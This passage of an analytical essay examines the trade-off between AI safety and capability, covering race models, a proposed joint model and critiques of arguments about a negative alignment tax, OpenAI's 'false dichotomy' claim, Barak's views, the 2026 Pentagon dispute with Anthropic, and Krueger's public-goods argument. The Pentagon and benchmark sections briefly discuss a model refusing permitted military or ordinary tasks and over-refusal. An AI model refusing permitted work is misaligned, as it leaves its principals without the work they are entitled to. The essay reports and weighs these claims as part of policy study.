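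The technology can also start out dangerous for everyone who uses it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when countries will deploy such a technology before they know how to control it. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the lagging country isn't very capable, the lagging country waits until it has caught up with the leader before using the risky technology.

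These models usually give each team one level of safety for all its work. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* objects that arguments about competition tend to assume a tax on every action. A company could reserve expensive, specially designed agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If those agents handled 1% of tasks at ten times the usual cost, the total cost would rise by 9%. $k$ would then be much smaller than the price of the safe agents suggests, provided the company could recognise the dangerous tasks in advance.

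### When a breakthrough doesn't make anyone safer

A model by Robert Trager and four co-authors includes the whole curve of possible choices, showing the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how competing companies choose points on this curve and what happens when a discovery makes safety cheaper.

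Suppose a company's system has a performance of 60 and a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. After the discovery, the company could raise that chance to 95% at the same performance, or raise performance to 75 at the same chance. If its rival raises performance to 75, the company may do the same, leaving both systems as risky as before. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation, and competition can make it strong enough to cancel the whole safety benefit.

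The result is different if companies have already reached a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive, because they then have little choice but to take the discovery's benefit as extra safety. Safety research may help most when companies are careless, since careless companies are likely to have pushed performance that far already. If companies are somewhat careful and still have room to improve performance, a small discovery may fail to improve safety where a large one would succeed. Modeling Cooperation also describes a case in which the discovery increases the total risk, but considers it highly unlikely in practice.

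This model links a trade-off between safety and performance to competition between sellers, which makes it useful for anyone who hopes to reduce risk by lowering the alignment tax. However, the curve itself is an assumption, and the discovery comes from outside the model, without anyone having to move researchers from capability to safety.

### Buying computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, include that decision. Each developer buys computing power at a given price and divides it between safety, $R_s$, and performance, $R_c$. Leaving out constants and using simpler letters than the paper does, the performance $P$ and the odds $O$ of avoiding a disaster are

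$$P = R_c^{\,b}, \qquad O = R_s^{\,a}\,P^{-q}.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ determine how quickly computing power produces safety and performance. The number $q$ sets how severe the trade-off is. If $q$ is 1, a system with 1% more performance has about 1% lower odds of being safe, given the same computing power for safety. A developer's chance of winning the contest is its share of everyone's total performance.

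Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1/2 and a developer has four-to-one odds (an 80% chance) of avoiding disaster. If it doubles its computing power for both purposes, that chance rises to 85% when $q$ is 0, stays at 80% when $q$ is 1, and falls to 74% when $q$ is 2. The paper finds that, for identical developers, cheaper computing power makes the outcome safer if $q$ is below $a/b$ and more dangerous if $q$ is above it.

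The paper also considers subsidizing a single developer. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can no longer compete, so the developer can use its cheap computing power for safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because it may intensify the race without ending it. Jensen's team solved the model on a computer for many sets of numbers, and describes these results as robust observations, not proofs.

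This model includes two of the three trade-offs. Computing power used for safety isn't available for performance, and lower performance reduces the chance of winning. The total isn't fixed, because a developer can buy more computing power. The connection with the first trade-off is weaker, since $q$ is an assumption about how much harder it becomes to keep a stronger system safe, rather than a result from training any system.

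The meaning of $q$ also shifts slightly. Jensen and his co-authors write that it could be low or negative when the market rewards only safe systems, as with self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. But buyers who insist on safe cars don't make those cars easier to build. Because $q$ combines both effects in a single number, a change in its value could come from engineering or from customers' tastes.

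### From test scores to a chance of winning

Models of training and models of races describe the loss from making a system safer in different units. In Young's model, the loss comes from an angle measurable inside the system. Experiments on safety training measure it in benchmark points. Race models depend on how much a given reduction in the chance of disaster lowers the chance of finishing first, and modelers usually assume this relationship.

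Converting benchmark results into the rate at which added safety lowers a developer's chance of winning requires several more numbers. Suppose safety training lowers a programming score by four points and the share of harmful answers from 30% to 5%. If scores normally rise by two points a month, the training sets the developer back two months. If each month's delay lowers its chance of winning by three percentage points, the training lowers that chance by six. The rate also depends on how much the training reduces the chance of disaster, which isn't the same as how much it reduces the share of harmful answers. If it reduces the chance of disaster by 12 percentage points, each point of safety lowers the chance of winning by half a point. If it reduces the chance of disaster by only one point, the rate is twelve times as high. The benchmark results don't show which reduction is closer to the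 truth.

Comparing the models shows where each gets its rate and what it omits.

| Model | Trade-off it covers | Where the rate of loss comes from | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Within-run conflict | An angle that one could measure | Research budgets, rivals, buyers, the choice of a safety target |
| Mattsson and colleagues | Closest to within-run conflict | A proof that gives no amount | Research budgets, rival developers, repeated exchanges |
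| *Safety tax functions* | Mainly research resources | An assumed curve of safety needs | Where the resources come from, how rivals react |
| Redwood Research | Depends on the definition of usefulness | An assumed set of options | Rivals who react, buyers |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Competitiveness gap in date | An assumed loss of one unit per unit of safety | Training, research budgets, buyers |
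| Trager and co-authors, as described by Modeling Cooperation | Competitiveness gap in performance | An assumed curve | The resources used to make a discovery |
| Jensen and colleagues | Research resources and competitiveness | An assumed exponent | Training, researchers, buyers as separate decision-makers |

Some toy models, including Gan's and Tsoy's, go beyond the first trade-off. But the models that do so tend to assume the relationship that training experiments are meant to measure.

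### What a joint model would need

A joint model would have to let each trade-off occur without the others. Let $R_0$ be the resources that capability research would have without any safety research, and let $d$ again be the displacement rate. Suppose training then determines the best capability $C^*$ for each safety level $s$, and a buyer compares products by their value $V$:

$$R_c = R_0 - d\,R_s, \qquad C = C^*(s;\,R_s, R_c), \qquad V = wC + us - p - hT.$$

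Here $w$ and $u$ are the values to the buyer of a point of capability and a point of safety, $p$ is the price, $T$ is the delay in months, and $h$ is the buyer's loss per month of delay. Within-run conflict means that $C^*$ falls as $s$ rises with resources held fixed. Research-resource competition means that $d$ is above zero. There is a competitiveness gap if a safer design lowers $V$ and rivals are free to sell a less safe one.

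The three invented cases are a useful test of these models. In case A, $C^*$ falls from 80 to 76, but the law makes every seller accept the same loss. In case B, $d$ is 1 for researchers, while $C^*$ stays the same because the method they develop doesn't reduce capability. In case C, only $p$ changes. A model that uses one number for several of these effects, as Jensen's $q$ does, can't reproduce all three cases.

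The model would need three more parts to follow the trade-offs over time: sales that pay for the next year's research, rivals that can copy published methods, and sellers that each choose $s$ while anticipating what the others will do. To represent risk, it would also need a link between the safety score and the chance of serious harm, including harm to people who never bought the product.

Such a model is unlikely to produce reliable forecasts soon. Experiments give only a lower limit on $C^*$, estimates of $d$ are guesses, and companies keep what they know about $w$ and $u$ to themselves. With so many free parameters, a theorist could get almost any result. Starting with a single safety measure, such as refusal training, would be more sensible. A company could measure the lost benchmark points directly, estimate $w$ and $u$ from trials with its customers, and try several values of $d$ to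 see whether its decision changes.

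## How arguments move from one meaning to another

Most people who disagree about the trade-off between safety and capability argue in ordinary prose, where a missing premise is easier to overlook than in an equation. For example, LessWrong's reference entry *Alignment Tax* says that if aligning a system loses no performance, there is "no reason to deploy an AI that is not aligned". This moves from a claim about one model's performance to a conclusion about which models to deploy. But the entry's definition of the tax also includes developers' time. A company in a hurry would therefore have a reason to skip a method that left every score intact but took six months to apply.

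An argument that moves from one meaning of the trade-off to another may leave out the premise that connects them. This can be an error, but it is a harmless abbreviation if the missing premise is true. Writing the premise down makes it possible to check.

### The negative alignment tax

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 grant-funded alignment researchers, recruiting them through forum posts and donating $40 to charity for each participant. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, 2024) reports that the researchers generally rejected two statements, and a later post gives the percentages. About 70% disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done", and about 65% disagreed that "advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals".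 The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capability work than the survey found.

That later post is *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). A negative tax would mean that a system is more capable because of its alignment. Jan Leike had already observed that alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, which *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* describes as a "negative performance tax". The 2024 post uses the shorter term for something broader:

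1. Most alignment researchers do not regard alignment and capability work as mutually exclusive.
2. RLHF made models less dangerous and also more capable. (*The subject changes from research to a model.*)
3. The leading laboratories all use RLHF, probably because they couldn't compete without it. (*The subject changes from a model to the market.*)
4. Researchers might therefore find a method that removes the danger of extinction and that every developer has to adopt.

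Such a method would improve capabilities "so clearly that they become competitively necessary for anyone attempting to build AGI".

The survey supports very little of this. As one commenter noted, both statements are extreme. "Some probability" could be one in a million, and "mutually exclusive" rules out any overlap, so a researcher who wanted to avoid nearly all spillover into capability could still disagree with both. More than 60% of the same respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Berg suggests that they think capability research is moving too fast for alignment research to speed it up much. If so, their view is close to the opposite of the post's conclusion, because a method that every developer needs to compete would have to add a lot of capability. However, the post presents the survey as what prompted it, so it doesn't strictly infer anything about models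 from the results.

The claim about RLHF depends on the baseline. It rests on a comparison with GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 without this training, which found GPT-4 both more useful and more aligned. A commenter objected that the training taught the model both to answer questions, which made it more useful and arguably more dangerous, and to refuse some of them, which made it safer and perhaps slightly less useful. Another commenter doubted that capability would suffer if the raters rewarded only helpful answers and ignored harm. Compared with a model trained that way, the safe model might well have a positive tax.

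One reply is that some techniques can serve either alignment or capability, depending on how people use them, while RLHF by its nature improves both. But when Niu's team trained a Llama model only to be helpful, it became far less safe, which counts against the claim about RLHF. Preference training makes a model safe only if the people who choose the preferences ask for safety.

To work, the argument needs the premise that a rival would need more resources to get the same capability without the safety. One of the commenters described a technique for which this premise is false. An agent can think through the consequences of an action before taking it, checking for efficiency, ethics or both. Including ethics takes slightly longer, so competition might force every company to check for efficiency but would give none of them a reason to check for ethics too.

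The paper expresses more hope for systems whose own goals include the welfare of others, on the grounds that important social skills may depend on such concern. This is possible, but a con artist can understand other people's feelings without caring about their welfare, so the skill and the concern may be separable too.

### One negative tax and two positive ones

Another commenter distinguished three things people might call the alignment tax, all concerning transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly).

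- Thing 1 is how much harder it is to build the technologically closest friendly transformative AI than the closest dangerous one.
- Thing 2 is how much harder we should expect transformative AI to be if it is friendly than if we ignore whether it is friendly or dangerous.
- Thing 3 is how much effort spent on alignment detracts, on average, from the capability or usefulness of AI.

The commenter argued that Thing 3 can be negative while the other two are positive, and that calling this situation optimistic is "way too hasty". For example, an alignment method could make today's models so useful to researchers that every AI project finishes a year earlier.

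| | Years without the method | Years with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Closest dangerous system | 8 | 7 |
| Closest friendly system | 12 | 11 |
| **Thing 1** | **4** | **4** |
| Likely project, if friendly | 14 | 13 |
| Likely project, friendly or not | 12 | 11 |
| **Thing 2** | **2** | **2** |

Thing 3 is negative in this case because the alignment work sped everything up. But the nearest dangerous system is still four years closer than the nearest friendly one, and people have one year less to prepare for it.

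The authors agreed that a negative Thing 3 doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. They said their claim was narrower: they want methods that improve both alignment and capability, so that anyone who wants the most capable AI will choose these methods over ones that offer similar capability without the alignment. This research goal is very nearly the argument's missing premise. The argument then becomes the reasonable conditional claim that competition will help to spread such a method if one exists. RLHF is a poor example of such a method, though the authors call their own examples weak and warn against pressing ahead with capabilities in the meantime.

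AE Studio was less cautious five months later, in February 2025, when its chief executive Judd Rosenblatt published *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*. In it he tells policymakers that "on balance, alignment is not a cost" and lists ten technical papers as examples of alignment as a competitive advantage. One is the paper by Lin and colleagues, whose averaging method reduced the losses from RLHF but didn't remove them. A smaller loss helps a company, but it isn't an advantage over a rival that skips the training. Another paper describes a way for a model to generate, recombine and refine its answers to planning problems. Most people would call that capability research, and anyone who counts it as alignment will find that alignment improves capability. All the findings he reports are about how well models perform, and none are about sales.

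The essay also proposes grants, computing credits and preferential contracts for firms that use the best alignment methods. If firms needed those methods to compete, they would adopt them without payment. A subsidy for the research is easier to defend, because rivals may copy a firm's new method for free, as in case B. But anyone who defends it this way accepts that alignment research can be a cost to the firm that does it, even when the resulting method has a negative tax.

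### A false dichotomy

Some people reject the trade-off on the ground that safety and capability aren't two separate things. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called it "a false dichotomy to talk about them separately". Rearranged into premises, the passage says roughly this:

1. Safety and capability are correlated in many ways.
2. OpenAI's best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. (*The subject changes from properties of AI to research.*)
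3. Progress on safety and progress on capability therefore often have to happen together.
4. It is therefore a false dichotomy to talk about them separately.

The last step is an error if taken literally, because two correlated things can still be measured separately, as doctors do with height and weight. OpenAI needs the distinction too. It ends the same paragraph by saying it is important that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases", and calculating that ratio requires measuring the two kinds of progress separately.

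The claim that safety and capability often have to progress together is easier to defend. It holds only if safety researchers could not have learned the same things from weaker models, or from strong models built by others. That is plausible for some of OpenAI's work. But to conclude that OpenAI makes people safer by building stronger models, one would also have to show that the value of what its researchers learn outweighs the danger of such models arriving sooner. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a forum post, treats RLHF as both an alignment and a capability technique, and compares how much it speeds up AI development with how much it improves the chance of success.

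Even a rising ratio of safety progress to capability progress may not be enough. Suppose yearly safety progress grows from 1 unit to 2.5 while yearly capability progress grows from 10 units to 20, so the ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.125. If each unit of capability progress requires 0.2 units of safety progress, the yearly shortfall in safety still grows from 1 unit to 1.5.

OpenAI's later position extends the argument to commercial products. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it learns about safety from "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems step by step and studying what happens. On this view, selling a product is partly safety research. The argument also assumes that customers' use reveals dangers that internal tests would miss, and reveals them before they become serious. This has probably been true of many small faults, but it is harder to rely on for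 a fault that could cause a catastrophe the first time it appears.

### Barak's version

Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, makes a similar claim about concepts but resists the comforting conclusion. He writes that "safety and alignment are AI capabilities", and then considers an argument that someone might build on this:

1. Safety is a capability.
2. Capabilities improve when people put more resources into them.
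3. As people use AI for more critical work, they will pay for the safety they need. (*The subject changes from a model to the market.*)
4. Safety will therefore take care of itself.

Barak sees "some truth" in this, but he says it assumes that markets and institutions will adapt as fast as AI improves, which he denies. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Airlines have always had a strong interest in keeping passengers alive, yet deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly a hundred. At that rate, they fall by a factor of only about two and a half in a decade. Barak thinks AI may go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in that time. Airlines could also track a simple outcome, whether the plane landed safely, while a general AI system can fail in as many ways as people can.

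His remedy is to always reserve a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power for safety research, monitoring and other protections. He therefore counts safety among a model's capabilities but budgets for it separately. These positions are compatible because the first describes what a good model can do, while the second concerns how a company should divide its computing power.

Whether safety is a capability depends on whose wishes count. If a capable system is one that does what people want, refusing to provide a bomb recipe fails the user who asked for it but serves the neighbours. Barak describes alignment as reasonable compliance with a written specification, and he accepts that somebody could write one that says "do maximum harm". A system that followed it perfectly would be aligned in his sense and very capable, but extremely unsafe. An argument from compliance to safety therefore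 needs a further premise about who writes the specification.

### From a race to ineffective weapons

American defence officials expressed the opposite view in early 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the US Department of War issued three memoranda on AI and innovation on 9 January, and Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech three days later. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a memo in which Hegseth called military AI a race where "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he also said that the department now treats barriers such as test and evaluation as operational risks.

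By mid-March, the department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that no American company had received this label before. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, defended the decision on CNBC. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's Soul Creates a Supply Chain Risk* quotes his objection to a "policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution". The constitution sets out the values and character Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Michael said the result would be "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor, ineffective protection".

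Neither official made the whole argument alone. Together, their statements form this one:

1. Military AI is a race, and the fastest side wins. (Hegseth)
2. Testing and other safeguards slow the department down. (Hegseth)
3. The department should therefore accept imperfect alignment. (Hegseth)
4. Anthropic has built its own policy preferences into Claude. (Michael; *the subject changes from delay to the quality of a product.*)
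5. Soldiers who depend on Claude will therefore get worse equipment. (Michael)

Hegseth is comparing risks. He concedes that imperfect alignment is dangerous and doesn't claim that safety makes AI worse. He could be right in a particular case. If three months of testing would raise the chance of losing a decisive lead by five percentage points and lower the chance of an equally bad accident by two, the department should skip the tests. If the numbers were reversed, it should run them. But Hegseth decides every case in advance, which assumes that delay is nearly always the greater danger.

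It also overlooks how much of a weapon's performance depends on alignment. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle is both unsafe and ineffective. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for measuring success by how fast it adopts technology rather than by reliability or performance. If that is right, those measurements can't show whether the faster systems work.

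Michael's claim is about performance, so it needs different evidence. For it to be true, Claude's training would have to make it refuse military tasks or do them badly, and a rival model would have to do them better. The department could test this by giving both models the same design problems. The training seems unlikely to make Claude get calculations about body armour wrong, because a model can learn to refuse some requests without getting worse at the others. It is more plausible that Claude would refuse to help with weapons. Gizmodo noted that the military was still using Claude at the time, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim unless the department had no replacement ready.

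Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asserts the opposite, saying that Claude should be like a person who has "good personal values while also being extremely good at their job". This comparison addresses skill but not willingness. A brilliant engineer who is a pacifist may decline to design a missile, and her skill is then no use to the army. Similarly, a model that declines some tasks could keep all its abilities and still be a worse product for a buyer who wants those tasks done.

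That suggests a defensible version of Michael's complaint, that the department doesn't want a supplier to decide which tasks its tools will perform. The department might reasonably choose another supplier over this dispute about control, but the dispute doesn't show that safety training makes equipment ineffective.

### From a benchmark to cutting corners

People who worry about safety also pass from test scores to the market. Delegation Risk Framework's *Alignment Tax Quantification* says that training a model for safety and human preferences "can lower measured performance, creating incentives to relax alignment under market pressure". It cites the experiments by Lin and colleagues:

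1. RLHF lowered the scores of OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on language tasks.
2. Training for safety and human preferences can therefore lower a model's measured performance.
3. Companies under market pressure therefore have an incentive to relax alignment. (*The subject changes from a model to the market.*)

AE Studio started from the same method, RLHF, and concluded that companies can't do without it. But Lin's team tested whether a small model kept the abilities it had learned in pretraining, while AE Studio was considering how useful the largest models are to people. A 2022 Anthropic paper, which the negative-tax post quotes, found that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost capability from RLHF, while larger ones gained. Both sides may therefore be right about the models, but neither has shown what buyers will do.

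Buyers' behaviour in the best-known case contradicts the pessimists. InstructGPT lost points on several public tests, but most of OpenAI's customers still preferred it to the unaligned model. A company that had dropped RLHF to recover those points would have had a less popular product. A company can also respond to lower scores by improving its training. The inference from lower scores to companies dropping alignment training needs the earlier premises about what buyers value and what rivals may do, which the test results don't establish.

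Over-refusal would be better evidence, because customers notice it. So the conclusion may be true of some safety measures even though the argument for it is weak.

Krueger reached a similar conclusion in his 2023 talk without relying on a benchmark. He started from expensive precautions, such as keeping a person in the loop, and added a premise that the other argument lacks, that protection from human extinction is a common good. A developer therefore pays for it alone while everyone shares the benefit. He imagined making a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, or one for every $125,000 of profit. The developer's own chance of dying is only one in a million, a risk that many people would take for a billion dollars.

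With that premise, it follows from the cost of safety that developers will provide too little of it, at least where no law or liability makes them pay for the risk to others. The argument doesn't establish how large the shortfall will be. If a precaution is cheap, a company may adopt it just to protect its reputation.

Krueger also described a "ditch of danger". A badly aligned system is of little use, so nobody has much reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful long before it becomes trustworthy. Suppose an agent that follows instructions half the time finds no buyers, while one that does so 99% of the time is used for a million tasks. The better agent is safer on each task, but it fails 10,000 times, while the worse one causes no failures because nobody uses it.

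This is a problem for the optimists too. If every company must adopt a method because it makes models useful, that method could lead them to deploy systems that are not yet safe enough. To rule that out, AE Studio would have to assume that the method makes systems safe enough by the time it makes them worth selling.

### Three questions

In all these arguments, a word such as "cost", "performance" or "safety" stays the same, but what it refers to changes. Readers can spot the change by checking the evidence and then the conclusion for what is lost or gained, by whom, and compared with what.

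| Argument | What the evidence is about | What the conclusion is about |
|---|---|---|
| Negative alignment tax | Usefulness that a model's users gain, compared with the same model before RLHF | Market position that a developer loses by leaving out safety, compared with rivals that include it |
| False dichotomy | Findings that safety researchers gain, compared with working on weaker models | Whether people can usefully discuss safety and capability separately |
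| Race and ineffective weapons | Time that the department loses, compared with its adversaries | Protection that soldiers lose, compared with equipment designed without Claude |
| Benchmark loss and market pressure | Test points that one small model loses, compared with its scores before RLHF | Sales that a careful company loses, compared with less careful rivals |

When the two answers differ, the argument needs a premise to connect them, and that premise may well be true. Krueger also argues from a developer's expenses to everyone's safety, but he explains why the two are connected.

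Asking what the aligned model is being compared with resolves most of the dispute over RLHF. The aligned model is more useful than a model without RLHF, but it may be slightly less useful than one trained only to be helpful. Only the second comparison shows what a company could gain by leaving out the safety training.

The same questions apply to everyday remarks. Suppose a manager says, "Safety testing lost us three months, so safe products can't compete." The evidence is that one company released its product three months later than it would have without testing, but the conclusion is that safe products lose customers to less safe ones. If every rival tested for just as long, the company lost no customers by testing. If a rival skipped the tests and took the company's buyers, the manager may have a point, though the tests may not have needed three months.
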